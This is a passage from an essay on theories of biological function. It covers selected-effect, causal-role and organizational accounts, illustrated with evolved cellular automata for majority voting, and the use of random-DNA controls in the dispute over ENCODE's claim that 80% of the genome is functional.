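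That answer is less attractive when a well-adapted mechanism makes something new. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses Ulrich Krohs's objection that Millikan's theory can't give functions to traits without a selection process of their own. Millikan's theory covers such traits with what she calls *derived* functions. A chameleon may turn a color that no chameleon has turned before, but the color still has the function of matching the background because it comes from a mechanism that selection favored for producing matches.

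### What the frog is snapping at

Sometimes we know that selection occurred but not which effect it favored. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, and in its natural surroundings enough of them are flies to keep it fed. We could say that the function of the frog's visual system is to detect flies, to detect food, or to detect small dark moving things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which description is correct when they all apply to the same things. Frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at small dark things leave equally many offspring if all the small dark things around them are flies.

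Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* solves part of this problem. He describes a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through stacked layers whose holes get smaller toward the bottom. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because their color doesn't affect whether they fit through the holes. Similarly, hearts were selected for pumping and not for their throbbing sound, even if the two always occur together, because a silent pump would have kept the animal alive just as well.

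The frog is a harder case because both descriptions refer to something that mattered. Being small, dark and in motion sets off the snap, and being food makes the snap worthwhile. Neander emphasizes what the visual system is able to respond to, while Millikan emphasizes what has to be there for the response to benefit the frog. They disagree about a frog that snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it. Neander holds that the visual system has correctly detected a small dark moving thing, while Millikan holds that the frog has made a mistake, because the pellet isn't food. Perhaps different parts of the process have different functions, but then an observer has to say which part the claim is about.

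The doubling rules raise a similar question. Suppose a search that tested widths up to 20 kept rule 1340716537107, which stops working at width 24. The rule malfunctions there if its function is to double any row, but not if its function is to double only the rows in the test. Only those tests caused the search to keep the rule, which is a reason to prefer the narrower function. But by that standard, a heart would have only the function of pumping under conditions that its ancestors had met, and we couldn't say that it was still doing its job in an astronaut.

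In 2022, Joshua Christie and colleagues pointed out that a trait can be helpful when rare and harmful when common, and that species can change the conditions under which selection acts on them. They argue that such cases are too widespread for functions in general to rest on selection for a single past benefit. Samir Okasha replied that the problem is less severe if the population usually settles at a stable mixture of animals with and without the trait. If either kind then becomes rarer, it does better and returns to its former share, so the trait's effects still help to explain why it persists. Garson replied that an effect can be a trait's function even if it explains only part of why the trait persists.

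The generalized theory has its own limits outside individual organisms. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, find that it avoids some of the objections to applying selected effects in ecology, where a species may have a role in an ecosystem that isn't copied as a whole.

### Evidence of selection without a record

A programmer may have a log of what her search tested and kept, but biologists have to infer past selection from what they can observe now. Tim Caro and colleagues compared where striped and unstriped members of the horse family live, and reported in 2014 that stripes were linked more consistently to biting flies than to predators or heat. In a later experiment, Caro's group dressed horses in striped, black or white coats, and fewer horseflies landed on the striped coats. The comparison suggests where stripes were useful and the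 experiment shows that they can reduce fly landings, but neither is direct evidence that stripes helped ancient zebras leave more offspring.

DNA can provide stronger evidence that selection has maintained something. Cows and pea plants both have histone H4, a protein that helps to package DNA, and the two versions differ in only 2 of their 102 amino acids. The lineages separated more than a billion years ago, so the versions would probably differ far more if selection hadn't acted against changes. The DNA that encodes the protein has changed much more, largely in ways that leave the protein the same. But a conserved sequence doesn't show which of its effects selection favored. To learn that, biologists have to find out what goes wrong when the protein changes.

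Functions are harder to identify in fossils because the conditions the organisms lived in may be impossible to reconstruct. Ron Amundson and George Lauder argue that paleontologists therefore can't use the selected-effects theory and must instead study how a fossil's parts could have worked. According to Allen and colleagues, Robert Brandon thinks the difficulty only shows how much evolutionary biology has left to do. The two positions are compatible, because a fossil's parts may have selected effects that nobody can discover.

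Biologists seldom study selection history before they attribute a function. *Selection is Inescapable* defends the importance of selection but grants this point. It proposes that biologists often use "function" to mean what a part would contribute to a fully working system in its natural environment. Observing how a heart works can also be good evidence of its selected effect, because an organ that takes a lot of resources to maintain and does one thing well has probably been under selection for doing it.

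A similar inference works for the doubling rules. Suppose an observer finds a three-color rule in an abandoned file. Before testing it, the observer thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it came from a search for doubling rules, and that otherwise someone drew it at random. About one random rule in 1.8 billion doubles, so if this one does, the odds become roughly 1,800 to 1 in favor of the search. The observer also has to consider that a search for some other ability might have kept the rule, with doubling as a by-product, like the biological by-products known as spandrels.

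According to the theory, a system with no selection history has no selected effects and can't malfunction. It may still be useful or steer toward a goal. For example, a thermostat whose parts came together by accident can keep a room warm. Whether training a neural network supplies the right kind of history is a separate question.

Rule 30 is sometimes present because of what it does and sometimes for other reasons. A complete list of all 256 rules would include it whatever its pattern looked like. The copies in Mathematica were there because they produced random-looking numbers, so on Wright's formula, at least, that was their function. On the stricter versions, we would also need to know whether rule 30 had been chosen over any alternatives.

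## Function as what a part does for a larger system

A physiologist can explain how blood circulates without knowing how hearts evolved. She divides circulation into smaller jobs and shows which organ does each one. On the *causal-role* theory, a part's function is the job it has in this kind of explanation. Swampman's heart therefore has the function of pumping as soon as the lightning creates it.

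### Cummins's analysis

Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) gave the theory its best-known form. It begins by rejecting the assumption, shared by most earlier accounts, that naming a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins thinks such explanations work only for artifacts. The upright of a sundial, for example, is there because somebody wanted its shadow to show the time. But suppose a stone fell onto a mosaic of the zodiac when an ancient building collapsed, and local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. Cummins accepts that the stone now has the function of showing the time, although this doesn't explain why the stone is there.

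Cummins makes a similar argument about the contractile vacuole, which gets rid of excess water in some single-celled organisms. Some marine species have it too, although their problem is too little water. He infers that what vacuoles do doesn't affect the process that produces them. He says selection can remove a bad genetic plan but cannot alter one. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* answers that a structure's function can help to cause its presence even in organisms that evolved. This seems right about populations, at least. In the zebra example, stripes would have stayed rare if they hadn't deterred flies.

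For Cummins, functions explain how a larger system manages to do something. On an assembly line, each worker or machine completes one task, and the tasks together produce a car. Of all the things a worker can do, his function on the line is whatever helps to explain how the line produces the car. In general, the function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of s's capacity to ψ, when

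(1) x is capable of φ-ing in s, and

(2) A appropriately and adequately accounts for s's capacity to ψ, partly by appealing to x's capacity to φ.

To apply this definition, someone chooses a capacity of the whole system (ψ), breaks it down into simpler capacities of the parts, and identifies what each part contributes (φ). If ψ is the circulatory system's capacity to carry food and oxygen around the body, the heart contributes pumping. A function doesn't have to help the organism survive. Cummins says pigeons' wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly even if flying became a waste of energy.

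### An automaton that finds the majority

Cellular automata are useful for testing this procedure because every part is visible. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das used a computer search to evolve rules for a single task. Within 298 steps, a ring of 149 cells should turn all black if more than half of them start black, and all white otherwise.

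The task is easy for anyone who can see the whole row and count, but each cell's new color depends on only seven cells, itself and three neighbors on each side. A rule that gives every cell the majority color of its neighborhood scores 0%, because solid black and white regions form and neither can expand.

A rule of this kind has 128 entries, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. Each run of the search began with 100 random rules. In each generation, it scored the rules on 100 random starting rows, kept the best 20, and replaced the other 80 by splicing together pairs of those 20. It then flipped each entry in the new rules with probability 0.016, or about two entries per rule. The run stopped after 100 generations.

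Of 300 runs, 11 ended with rules that give the same answer almost every time. Another 280 produced rules that give one answer unless the row contains a large enough block of the other color, which then spreads over everything. Such rules do badly on long rows, which are likely to contain a large block somewhere whichever color is in the majority. The other nine runs found a better method. Here is how one rule of each type did on random rows, where the two colors are usually close to equal:

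| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always answers white | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Answers black unless it finds a large white block | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Uses a spreading checkerboard | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The checkerboard rule first turns mostly black stretches solid black and mostly white stretches solid white. The border stays still where black lies to the left of white. Where white lies to the left of black, a checkerboard forms between them and spreads one cell per step in both directions.

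Suppose the ring has settled into a block of 85 black cells and a block of 64 white cells. The checkerboard starts at one border between them, and its two edges approach the other border from opposite sides. The edge crossing the white block reaches that border after about 64 steps, when 21 black cells remain. The collision produces a new edge, with black behind it, that moves through the checkerboard at three cells per step. At about step 128, it catches the checkerboard's other edge, which moves at one cell per step, and the ring is then entirely black.

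Cummins's procedure gives each part a role in deciding the majority:

| Part | What it can do | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Still border | Stay in one place | Gives the two checkerboard edges a common finishing line |
| Checkerboard edges | Cross a region at one cell per step | Compare the widths of the two regions |
| Fast edge | Cross the checkerboard at three cells per step | Fills the ring with the color of the wider region |

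Crutchfield and colleagues call these borders and edges *particles* and say that they carry information. Here, the time when an edge arrives depends on the width of the region it has crossed. The comparison works only if the edges move at equal speeds. In another of the nine rules, the edge that crosses white regions closes in only half as fast as the one that crosses black regions. Under that rule, a row that was 52% black settled into the same blocks of 85 and 64 cells, and white won.

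In *Cellular Automata with a Purpose*, Alan Creak (1994) studies earlier automata from the same research and doubts that the particles compute the answer. He asks how, if they did, the answer could end up in the regions between them. He suggests reading a white region as meaning that white leads there and a checkerboard as meaning that the colors are tied. On that reading, much of what the automata do is bad logic, because the checkerboard often advances into a white region without evidence that white has lost its lead.

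The two analyses give the same parts different roles, and Cummins's definition counts a role as a function only if the analysis behind it is adequate. An analysis can be tested by whether it predicts the rule's accuracy. A simplified model that used only the types of particles, their speeds, their collisions and how often each type appears predicted an accuracy of 77.5% for the checkerboard rule, exactly the measured figure. For one of the rule's ancestors, the model predicted 74.7%, compared with a measured 69.1%. This is good evidence for the particle analysis, though a better account of the regions might predict accuracy equally well.

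### Why no rule is perfect

Other searches have reached about 86% accuracy on rings of 149 cells, but no two-color rule with a fixed neighborhood can be right about every ring of every length. Creak suspected this but could not prove it, and Crutchfield and colleagues report that others have since proved it. One way to prove it starts from Creak's observation that a correct rule must preserve the majority at every step. Any row could be a starting row, so if a mostly black row became mostly white, the rule would have to finish with white, the wrong answer for the mostly black row.

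In a ring made of one long black block and one long white block, the insides of the blocks can't change, because a row that is all black or all white has to stay as it is. So one step changes the number of black cells by some amount c that depends only on the two borders, however long the blocks are. If black leads by one cell, c can't be negative, or black would lose its majority. By the same reasoning for white, c can't be positive, so c = 0.

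Now suppose a single black cell deep inside the white block becomes k black cells after one step. The same argument about leads of one cell gives k = 1. So a ring that is white except for one black cell will still have exactly one black cell after every step, and will never turn white as it should.

### Taking a part away

If a part has a role, removing it should usually make a difference. Crutchfield and colleagues tested this in ancestors of the checkerboard rule by flipping the table entries that maintain the checkerboard. An ancestor from generation 8 already produced checkerboards on some rows, but its accuracy stayed at 50% without them. In an ancestor from generation 17, the same change reduced accuracy from 59.5% to 54%. The checkerboard had no role in the early rule and acquired one later. On the causal-role theory, it had that function as soon as it helped, whereas on the selected-effect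 theory it had the function only once the search had kept some rule because of it.

They report no such test on the finished rule. If its white-to-black borders stayed still instead of opening into a checkerboard, nothing would compare the widths of neighboring regions. The row would presumably freeze into black and white stripes, as it does when each cell copies its local majority.

Removing a part can also fail to reveal its function. Ernest Nagel proposed that a part with a function is necessary for the process it serves, as chlorophyll is for photosynthesis. Cummins objects that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, even though his right kidney could normally do this alone. Paley's test, in which he removes a part of a watch to see whether the watch slows down, has the same weakness.

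### Too many functions

The usual objection to the causal-role theory is that it counts too many effects as functions. Harry Frankfurt and Brian Poole pointed out in 1966 that heart sounds contribute to health because doctors use them in diagnosis. They were criticizing an earlier theory, on which functions are effects that keep an organism in working order, but their example is awkward for Cummins too. We can treat a doctor, a stethoscope and a patient as the larger system. This system can detect a leaking valve partly because hearts make noise, so in that analysis, making noise is the heart's function.

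Cummins can accept this result because, on his account, every function is relative to an analysis. He says "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong only because people usually have circulation in mind. He is more concerned with excluding trivial analyses. The beating of the heart explains why the circulatory system makes a throbbing noise, but he doesn't want this alone to give the heart the function of throbbing.

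He answers that talk of functions is more appropriate when the parts' capacities are less sophisticated than the whole's, when they differ from it in kind, and when the organization of the parts explains more of what the whole does. The checkerboard rule fits all three conditions well. The movement of edges at fixed speeds is much simpler than a decision about a majority, differs from it in kind, and produces it only because of how the edges are arranged. The noise of the circulatory system fits the conditions poorly because it is just the sum of the noises its parts make. Cummins admits that these are differences of degree.

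Cummins's standards exclude trivial analyses but not harmful systems. A tumor's capacity to grow and spread may depend on a complicated arrangement of cells and blood vessels, so an analysis of it could easily meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers count it as a virtue that the theory can give parts functions in disease and death, while others find this too remote from how biologists talk. A cancer researcher might well want to know what each part contributes to a tumor, but couldn't conclude from that whether the tumor as a whole is for anything.

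The theory also has trouble with malfunction. As Allen and colleagues note, it implies that anything with a function must be able to perform it now. On this view, a heart that can't pump properly because it has a large hole has lost its function rather than failed to perform it. Cummins allows people to say that a safety device is for preventing accidents even if it can't prevent any, but they are then talking about somebody's intentions.

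Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies and brains work use a more minimal notion of function, together with a notion of normal, proper function, which can be a selected effect, rather than Cummins's original notion. Millikan (2021) thinks it is pointless to argue over which single analysis is correct, and holds that biology can use both her notion and Cummins's. This seems sensible as long as people say which notion they mean, since the checkerboard in generation 17 has a function under one and perhaps not under the other.

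### Parts that help to maintain themselves

In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Cristián Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed a stricter theory that also doesn't require a history of selection. On their *organizational* theory, a part's function is an effect that helps maintain a complex, organized system, which in turn maintains the part. For example, a heart circulates blood, which brings the heart's own cells the oxygen and nutrients they need to survive.

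This excludes most of the unwanted functions. The throbbing sound normally does nothing to keep the animal alive. The particles in the checkerboard rule also have no function on this theory, because a computer maintains the row whatever they do, and they disappear once they have determined the answer.

Diagnosis is still a problem for the theory, because a heart murmur may lead a doctor to repair the heart that made it. Supporters can reply that the doctor isn't part of the patient's organization. But an animal also depends on air, food and often other animals, so they need a principled reason to exclude the doctor.

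The organizational theory has more trouble explaining reproduction. Cummins mentions salmon that die from reproducing, so their sex organs don't maintain the fish that maintains them. The theory can treat parents and offspring as parts of one system that lasts for generations. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez object that this gives the theory the same structure as Wright's, since a trait would then exist in the offspring because of what it did in the parents. If they are right, the organizational theory can explain the heart's function without appealing to history, but it can't do so for every biological function.

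### Disturbing a system to find its goal

A part can have a role in a system that has no goal. To find out whether the system has one, we can name a possible goal, disturb the system in ways that would keep it from that goal if it carried on as before, and see whether it changes what it does and gets there anyway. Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel later developed this idea, which goes back to the 1943 paper on negative feedback by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow.

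A thermostat can keep a room at a steady temperature only within limits. Suppose it is set to 20°C, the room loses heat in proportion to the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, and the heater runs a quarter of the time when it is 10°C outside. If the outside temperature drops to 0°C, the heater runs half the time and the room stays at about 20°C. At −20°C outside, the heater runs constantly, and in colder weather the room falls below 20°C.

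Disturbances can also show more exactly what the goal is. If someone holds an ice cube against the thermostat's sensor, the heater runs until the room is far too hot. This shows that the thermostat steers toward 20°C at its sensor. The person who bought it wanted a warm room, and the thermostat serves that purpose only when the sensor is at the same temperature as the room.

A marble in a bowl also seems to pass. It returns to the bottom when pushed to any side, by a different route each time. When a marble of mass m is displaced a small distance x in a bowl of radius R, the force pulling it back is about mgx/R, so a larger disturbance even gets a stronger correction.

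Sommerhoff and Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the response be independent in principle. If someone cuts the thermostat's wire, the room still cools but the heater no longer responds. But moving the marble up the side of the bowl always brings in the force that returns it, because the slope under the marble supplies that force. A more recent theory, by Daniel McShea and colleagues, makes the marble harder to exclude because it explains goal-directed behavior by a larger field that surrounds and directs a system, such as the gradient of gene expression that directs cells in an embryo. Critics find this theory too permissive, and the bowl does resemble such a field.

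A harder test is whether a system can get around a barrier. A dog on its way to food goes around a fence, but a marble rolling downhill stops at a ridge. The thermostat also fails, because it has no other way to warm the room if its heater breaks. Finding another route is therefore a matter of degree, like the measures of goal-directedness based on prediction.

Rule 30 fails the test for the most obvious end, producing its usual pattern. Under its rule table, flipping only a cell's left neighbor always flips the cell's new color. Changing one cell therefore changes the cell to its right at the next step, the cell beyond that at the step after, and so on forever, so the pattern never recovers. The pattern does keep widening by one cell on each side after almost any change to its interior, but its edges would have grown the same way without the change, so the widening doesn't correct for it.

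Under the checkerboard rule, a stray white cell in a large black region will usually disappear, so the rule restores solid regions. But if someone flips enough cells during the run to change the majority, the row will probably settle on the new majority color, because it contains no record of how it began. The rule therefore steers the row toward a single color more reliably than toward the color that was in the majority at the start.

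Feedback may not account for every goal. A dog digging for a bone where none is buried has a goal in the ordinary sense, but there is no bone whose distance it could sense. The dog presumably has some internal representation of a bone, which a simple feedback account leaves out.

### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

The British management theorist Stafford Beer proposed a much simpler rule, that the purpose of a system is what it does. He meant it as a better starting point for studying an organization than its managers' stated intentions. In *The Purpose of a System is What It Does*, Dash (2024) recommends starting from the assumption that "the machine is never broken", meaning that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce.

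In April 2025, Scott Alexander criticized the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he argues, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. He points out that the hospital is trying to cure as many people as possible, but cancer is hard to cure. Assistant Village Idiot's *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does* (2025) quotes a passage in which he adds that people use the phrase to claim, for example, that the police must exist to tolerate crime because they solve so little of it, and never to say that airlines exist to transport people.

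In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander discusses readers' comments on the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does". The most popular defense was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agrees that we should consider this, but he thinks the maxim wrongly presents it as the only possible explanation. Another reader suggested that side effects become part of a system's purpose when the people in charge have taken them into account and gone ahead anyway. Alexander replies that this is neither how people use the phrase nor a fair use of the word "purpose".

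Taken literally, the maxim removes the difference between a function and a by-product. Bus exhaust doesn't help explain how passengers get to work, so it has no function in transporting them, even under Cummins's permissive theory. The maxim also makes failure impossible. Creak remarks that the evolved automata may be reliable solutions to "some other, unidentified, problem". Such a problem always exists, because producing whatever the rule produces counts as one, and by that standard the checkerboard rule is right 100% of the time.

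The popular defense is more useful because we can test it by disturbing the system. If the hospital's goal were a cure rate of two-thirds, it would refuse an affordable drug that cured more patients, or let other treatment get worse until the rate fell back. If it adopts the drug and the rate rises, the old rate was only the best it could do. A police force that repeatedly turned down cheap, effective ways to solve crimes would give us some reason to suspect a hidden purpose.

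Such a test may not give a single answer. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that institutions always have several purposes, which often conflict. A grocery store may stock less tasty produce because it survives shipping better and still sells. Offering the store tastier fruit that spoils quickly would show how much taste it will give up to reduce spoilage, but the store could refuse and still have selling good fruit as one of its purposes.

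## Comparison with random controls

Before treating an activity as a sign of function, an observer can measure how often comparable systems with no function show it. In drug trials, researchers count recoveries among patients given a placebo for the same reason, since some patients would recover without the drug. Judgments about purpose need this precaution whether they concern DNA, cellular automata or animal ornaments.

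Suppose that a fraction f of the things in a collection have a function and always show some activity, while the rest show it by chance at a rate r. The fraction that shows the activity is then

a = f + (1 − f)r, so f = (a − r)/(1 − r).

If 80% of the systems in a collection are active and systems without a function are never active, then 80% of the collection has a function. If 60% of systems without a function are active by chance, the share with a function drops to 50%, and if 78% are, it drops to about 9%. The observer sees 80% activity in all three cases, so they need a control to measure how often systems without a function are active. Systems made at random are good candidates because nobody chose them for anything and no selection process kept them.

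### The genome that was 80% functional

Only about 2% of the human genome codes for proteins. In 2012, a large project called ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) reported that 80.4% of the genome took part in at least one biochemical event in at least one of the 147 cell types it surveyed. These events included transcription, in which a cell copies DNA into RNA, and the binding of proteins to DNA. ENCODE described this as biochemical function, and many journalists reported that the project had disproved the existence of "junk" DNA. Tom Gingeras, one of ENCODE's senior scientists, said in National Geographic's *ENCODE: the rough guide to the human genome* that almost every nucleotide (DNA letter) had "a function of some sort or another". Ewan Birney, who led the analysis, thought the other 20% might not be junk either, because the body has a few thousand cell types and ENCODE had examined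 only 147.

But every additional cell type also gives chance another opportunity. Suppose a useless stretch of DNA has a 1% chance of showing some event in any one cell type, independently of the others. Its chance of showing an event in at least one of 147 types is

1 − 0.99¹⁴⁷ ≈ 77%.

Real cell types have a lot in common, so the true figure would rise more slowly. Still, a survey that counts any event in any cell needs a control that counts events the same way.

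The evolutionary biologist Dan Graur was the harshest critic. According to *The Vigilante*, a profile of him, he accused ENCODE of reasoning that because some functional regions are transcribed, all transcribed regions must be functional. He showed an audience a photograph of chewing gum stuck to a shoe as an example of a function by ENCODE's definition. Bradley Bernstein, an ENCODE researcher, said the criticism was too over-the-top to deserve a response. Graur's more substantial argument, in the abstract of his 2013 paper as quoted on the blog Occam's Typewriter, was that selection protects less than 10% of the genome from change, by then-current estimates. This matters much more if a function has to be a selected effect than if it only has to be a causal role.

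*Ford Doolittle critique of ENCODE* (2013) describes Doolittle's thought experiment of running the ENCODE survey on species with much larger genomes than ours. A lungfish has about 30 times as much DNA as a human, and an onion about five times as much. If the survey found about as many "functional elements" in these species as in humans, most of their extra DNA would presumably be junk, or would do something that doesn't depend on its exact sequence. If the number rose with genome size, either onions would need far more functional elements than people do, or ENCODE's definition would include many sites that biologists wouldn't ordinarily consider functional.

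In *The ENCODE project* (2013), Sean Eddy, who had helped to plan ENCODE, criticized both its publicity and the squabble that followed, which he thought did no justice to its results. He told Scientific American, in *Friction over Function*, that what we know about genomes fits a "glorious mess" better than a perfect machine. He was referring partly to a calculation about mutations. Everyone is born with new ones, and if most of the genome were critical to health, humans would have accumulated enough damage to die out. Models of this kind suggest that at least 85 to 90% of the genome isn't critical, even if it is chemically active.

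Eddy also proposed the missing control, a "random genome" project. Researchers would put millions of letters of random DNA into a cell, run ENCODE's tests on that DNA, and compare the results with those for the cell's own DNA. Nobody could build one in 2013, but several groups have since tried smaller or less random versions.

### Scrambled DNA in mouse eyes

White, Myers and colleagues (*Massively parallel in vivo enhancer assay*, 2013) studied Crx, a protein that helps to control genes in the light-sensing cells of the eye. Crx recognizes a short DNA sequence that also occurs at many places where Crx doesn't bind. The researchers attached pieces of DNA to a gene for a fluorescent protein, put them into the retinas of living mice, and measured how each piece changed the gene's output. They compared 1,300 pieces that Crx binds in the genome with 3,000 controls. They made random DNA by scrambling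 the letters of real sequences.

Most of the 1,300 random pieces of DNA that White and colleagues tested affected the gene. *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (The Finch and Pea, 2013), White's own account, explains that this wasn't measurement error, because each piece had its own reproducible effect. If the researchers had defined functional DNA as any piece that reliably changes the gene's output, most random DNA would have qualified.

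The spread of results from random DNA served as an *empirical null distribution*, a measured record of what to expect when there is no function. As a group, the pieces that Crx binds differed from this distribution, but the unbound pieces didn't, even though they contained many of the sequences that Crx recognizes and the random pieces contained very few. White (2013), in *Finding function in the genome part 2*, says that without the random controls, the unbound DNA also "would have looked very functional", though slightly less so than the bound DNA.

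The experiment tested the pieces on small loops of DNA outside the chromosomes, so it couldn't show how their surroundings in a chromosome would affect them. White agreed with a reader that these surroundings have an effect, but predicted that bound DNA as a group would still differ from random DNA.

Controls pass less often when the test requires a more specific effect. *Multiplex enhancer-reporter assays uncover unsophisticated TP53 enhancer logic* looked for DNA that raises a gene's output when the protein p53 is abundant. Of 859 regions that p53 binds, 350 (about 41%) passed, compared with about 1% of the controls. The controls were ordinary stretches of the genome, which may pass more or less often than random DNA. Even so, a result about 40 times as common in the p53-bound regions as in the controls is much better evidence of function than one that most scrambled DNA can produce.

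### A gene written backward

Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, built a far longer control by reversing the order of about 101,000 letters of human DNA around the gene *HPRT1*, so that GATTC, for example, would become CTTAG. This destroys the gene and the evolved signals that regulate it but keeps the proportions of the letters and the pattern of repeats. They put the normal and reversed versions into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells.

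In yeast, each version had about three times as many transcription start sites per 100,000 DNA letters as yeast's own genome. To test whether these start sites could do anything useful, Camellato and colleagues used yeast that couldn't make histidine, a nutrient it needs. They placed the missing gene beside eight of the start sites, four in each version. In all eight cases, the yeast could grow without added histidine. The start sites therefore had a causal role in keeping the cell alive once they were next to a useful gene, even though they had no history of selection in yeast.

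In the mouse cells, by contrast, the backward version was silent at both places where the researchers inserted it. They found between 0 and 4 fragments of RNA from it, fewer than the 10 to 30 that typically came from stretches of mouse DNA of similar length with no genes. The normal version worked in the mouse cells and could even replace the mouse's own copy of the gene.

The backward DNA could have been inactive because reversing it created extra CG pairs. Reversal turns every GC into a CG, and CG pairs are rare in mammals and can attract proteins that shut genes down. The backward version had 4,499 CG pairs, compared with 1,202 in the normal one. To test this explanation, Camellato and colleagues built another backward version with one letter deleted from every CG. The chemical marks of repression disappeared, but the DNA remained inactive.

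Researchers have concluded that DNA is active by default in yeast and inactive by default in mouse stem cells. If so, transcription of a stretch of DNA is weak evidence that it has a function in yeast, and stronger evidence in mouse stem cells. Other groups have found that yeast also transcribes random DNA, bacterial chromosomes and a sequence designed to store data, which supports the conclusion about yeast.

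The conclusion about mammals is based on one sequence and a close variant of it, tested in one kind of cell. The human genome has long noncoding RNAs about once every 50,000 to 100,000 letters. If they were scattered at random, a stretch of 101,000 letters would have none between 13% and 36% of the time. Camellato and colleagues acknowledge that a single silent stretch is therefore not very surprising.

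### Plant DNA in human cells

A larger control already existed in a line of human cells. *Molecular organization of recombinant human-Arabidopsis chromosomes in hybrid cell lines* (2021) reports that these cells carry segments of chromosomes from *Arabidopsis*, a small flowering plant, inside human chromosome 15. Plant DNA isn't random, but its control signals evolved for plant cells, and Brett Adey and Austen Ganley checked that it was effectively random in human cells.

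The biochemist Larry Moran reports their early result in *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (Sandwalk, 2025), quoting a New Scientist article. The plant DNA had about 80% as many transcription start sites per thousand letters of noncoding DNA as human DNA did. Moran takes this as strong evidence that almost all the activity ENCODE detected was noise.

In a conference abstract, *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome*, Ganley, Adey and colleagues (2026) draw a more cautious conclusion. Most of the sites where transcription started in the plant DNA were unrelated to the plant's genes, which suggests that the human cells were starting it at random. But transcription was sparser than in human DNA, especially when they counted only RNA with the tail that cells add to most finished messages. They think many human transcripts exist because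 of selection, and describe human transcription overall as a mix of noise and function.

### Which random genome?

The same group reached a much lower estimate of noise by computer. Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, used Puffin-D, a machine learning model that predicts from a DNA sequence where transcription will start. They ran it on the real human genome and on several randomized versions:

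| Version of the genome | Predicted start sites | Share of the real genome's |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2,258,412 | 100% |
| Backward | 522,771 | 23% |
| Shuffled within short windows, keeping the frequencies of neighboring pairs | 444,570 | 20% |
| Shuffled over long stretches, keeping the frequencies of pairs | 17,272 | 0.8% |
| Shuffled within short windows, keeping only the frequencies of letters | 8,498 | 0.4% |
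| Shuffled over long stretches, keeping only the frequencies of letters | 101 | 0.004% |

Every control had far fewer start sites than the real genome, but the controls differed from one another by a factor of about 5,000. Anyone comparing a genome with random DNA therefore has to decide which features of the real genome the random DNA should share, and the estimate of noise depends heavily on that decision.

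Adey and colleagues suggest that selection may have favored the extra transcription, or that mutation may tend to produce sequences where transcription can start. The second explanation doesn't require the transcription to have a function. A thorough shuffle removes the effects of both mutation and selection, so we can't tell from a difference between the real genome and the shuffled one which of them was responsible.

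Repeats, which mostly come from DNA that copies itself around the genome, make up about 40% of the genome but contain only 6 to 10% of the transcription start sites. Shuffling the repeats didn't lower the number of start sites in them, so transcription there already seems to be at the background level.

The predictions may be wrong for DNA unlike anything the model learned from. Puffin-D correctly predicted that both backward versions of *HPRT1* would be silent, but this is a small test, and Adey and colleagues say that experiments on random DNA in human cells must confirm the result. The closest experiment so far used plant DNA, and its figure of 80% is hard to reconcile with their 23%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the 80% is a measurement on plant DNA and human noncoding DNA and the 23% is a prediction for the whole human genome. Even so, they leave a wide range of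 possible values for r.

In Sandwalk's *Pervasive transcription = genes + noise* (2026), Moran objects to the paper. ENCODE had reported that cells transcribe at least 75% of the genome, but the number of places where transcription starts doesn't show how much DNA it covers. Moran estimates that about 19,500 protein-coding genes, averaging 61,760 letters each, cover 39% of the genome. Most of that length consists of introns, which cells transcribe and then cut out. Other genes bring the total to about 45%, so known genes account for most of the transcribed DNA.

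Moran also points out that the genome probably has no more than 25,000 genes, compared with more than two million start sites. To him, this suggests that most start sites don't matter, while Adey and colleagues take a similar mismatch as a sign that genes can't explain the excess. Both could be right, because if mutation tends to create start sites, they would be more common than in shuffled DNA and still mostly useless.

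ENCODE's descriptions have become more careful. *Perspectives on ENCODE* describes nearly a million sites in the human genome as *candidate* control elements that "may serve functional roles". *Genomic indicators of gene function* describes junk as the null hypothesis, meaning that researchers must demonstrate a function before claiming one.

### Evolved and random automata

An experimenter can use cellular automata to make both the purposeful systems and the random controls. Wolfram did this in November 2025 with four-color rules. In one experiment, he wanted a single colored cell to grow into a row of equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps.

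Wolfram used the same kind of search as for his other goals, undoing a random change only if it increased the number of cells in the final row that differed from the target. Keeping changes that leave this number the same lets the search move among equally good rules when no single change would be an improvement. One run reached the target exactly after about 4,000 attempted changes. Wolfram usually stopped at 10,000, and by then only a small fraction of runs had found a perfect solution.

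Wolfram then compared the evolved rules' patterns with those of rules drawn at random. He compressed each pattern with ordinary file-compression software and recorded its compressed size. Repetitive patterns shrink to almost nothing, while random-looking ones barely shrink. He reports that random rules mostly gave one extreme or the other, and that the evolved rules tended to fall in between. The evolved rules' patterns often had repeated motifs and parts that worked fairly independently of one another, which he describes as patches of visible mechanism. During the search, the compressed size rose as the rules began to produce complicated patterns, then fell as they approached the target.

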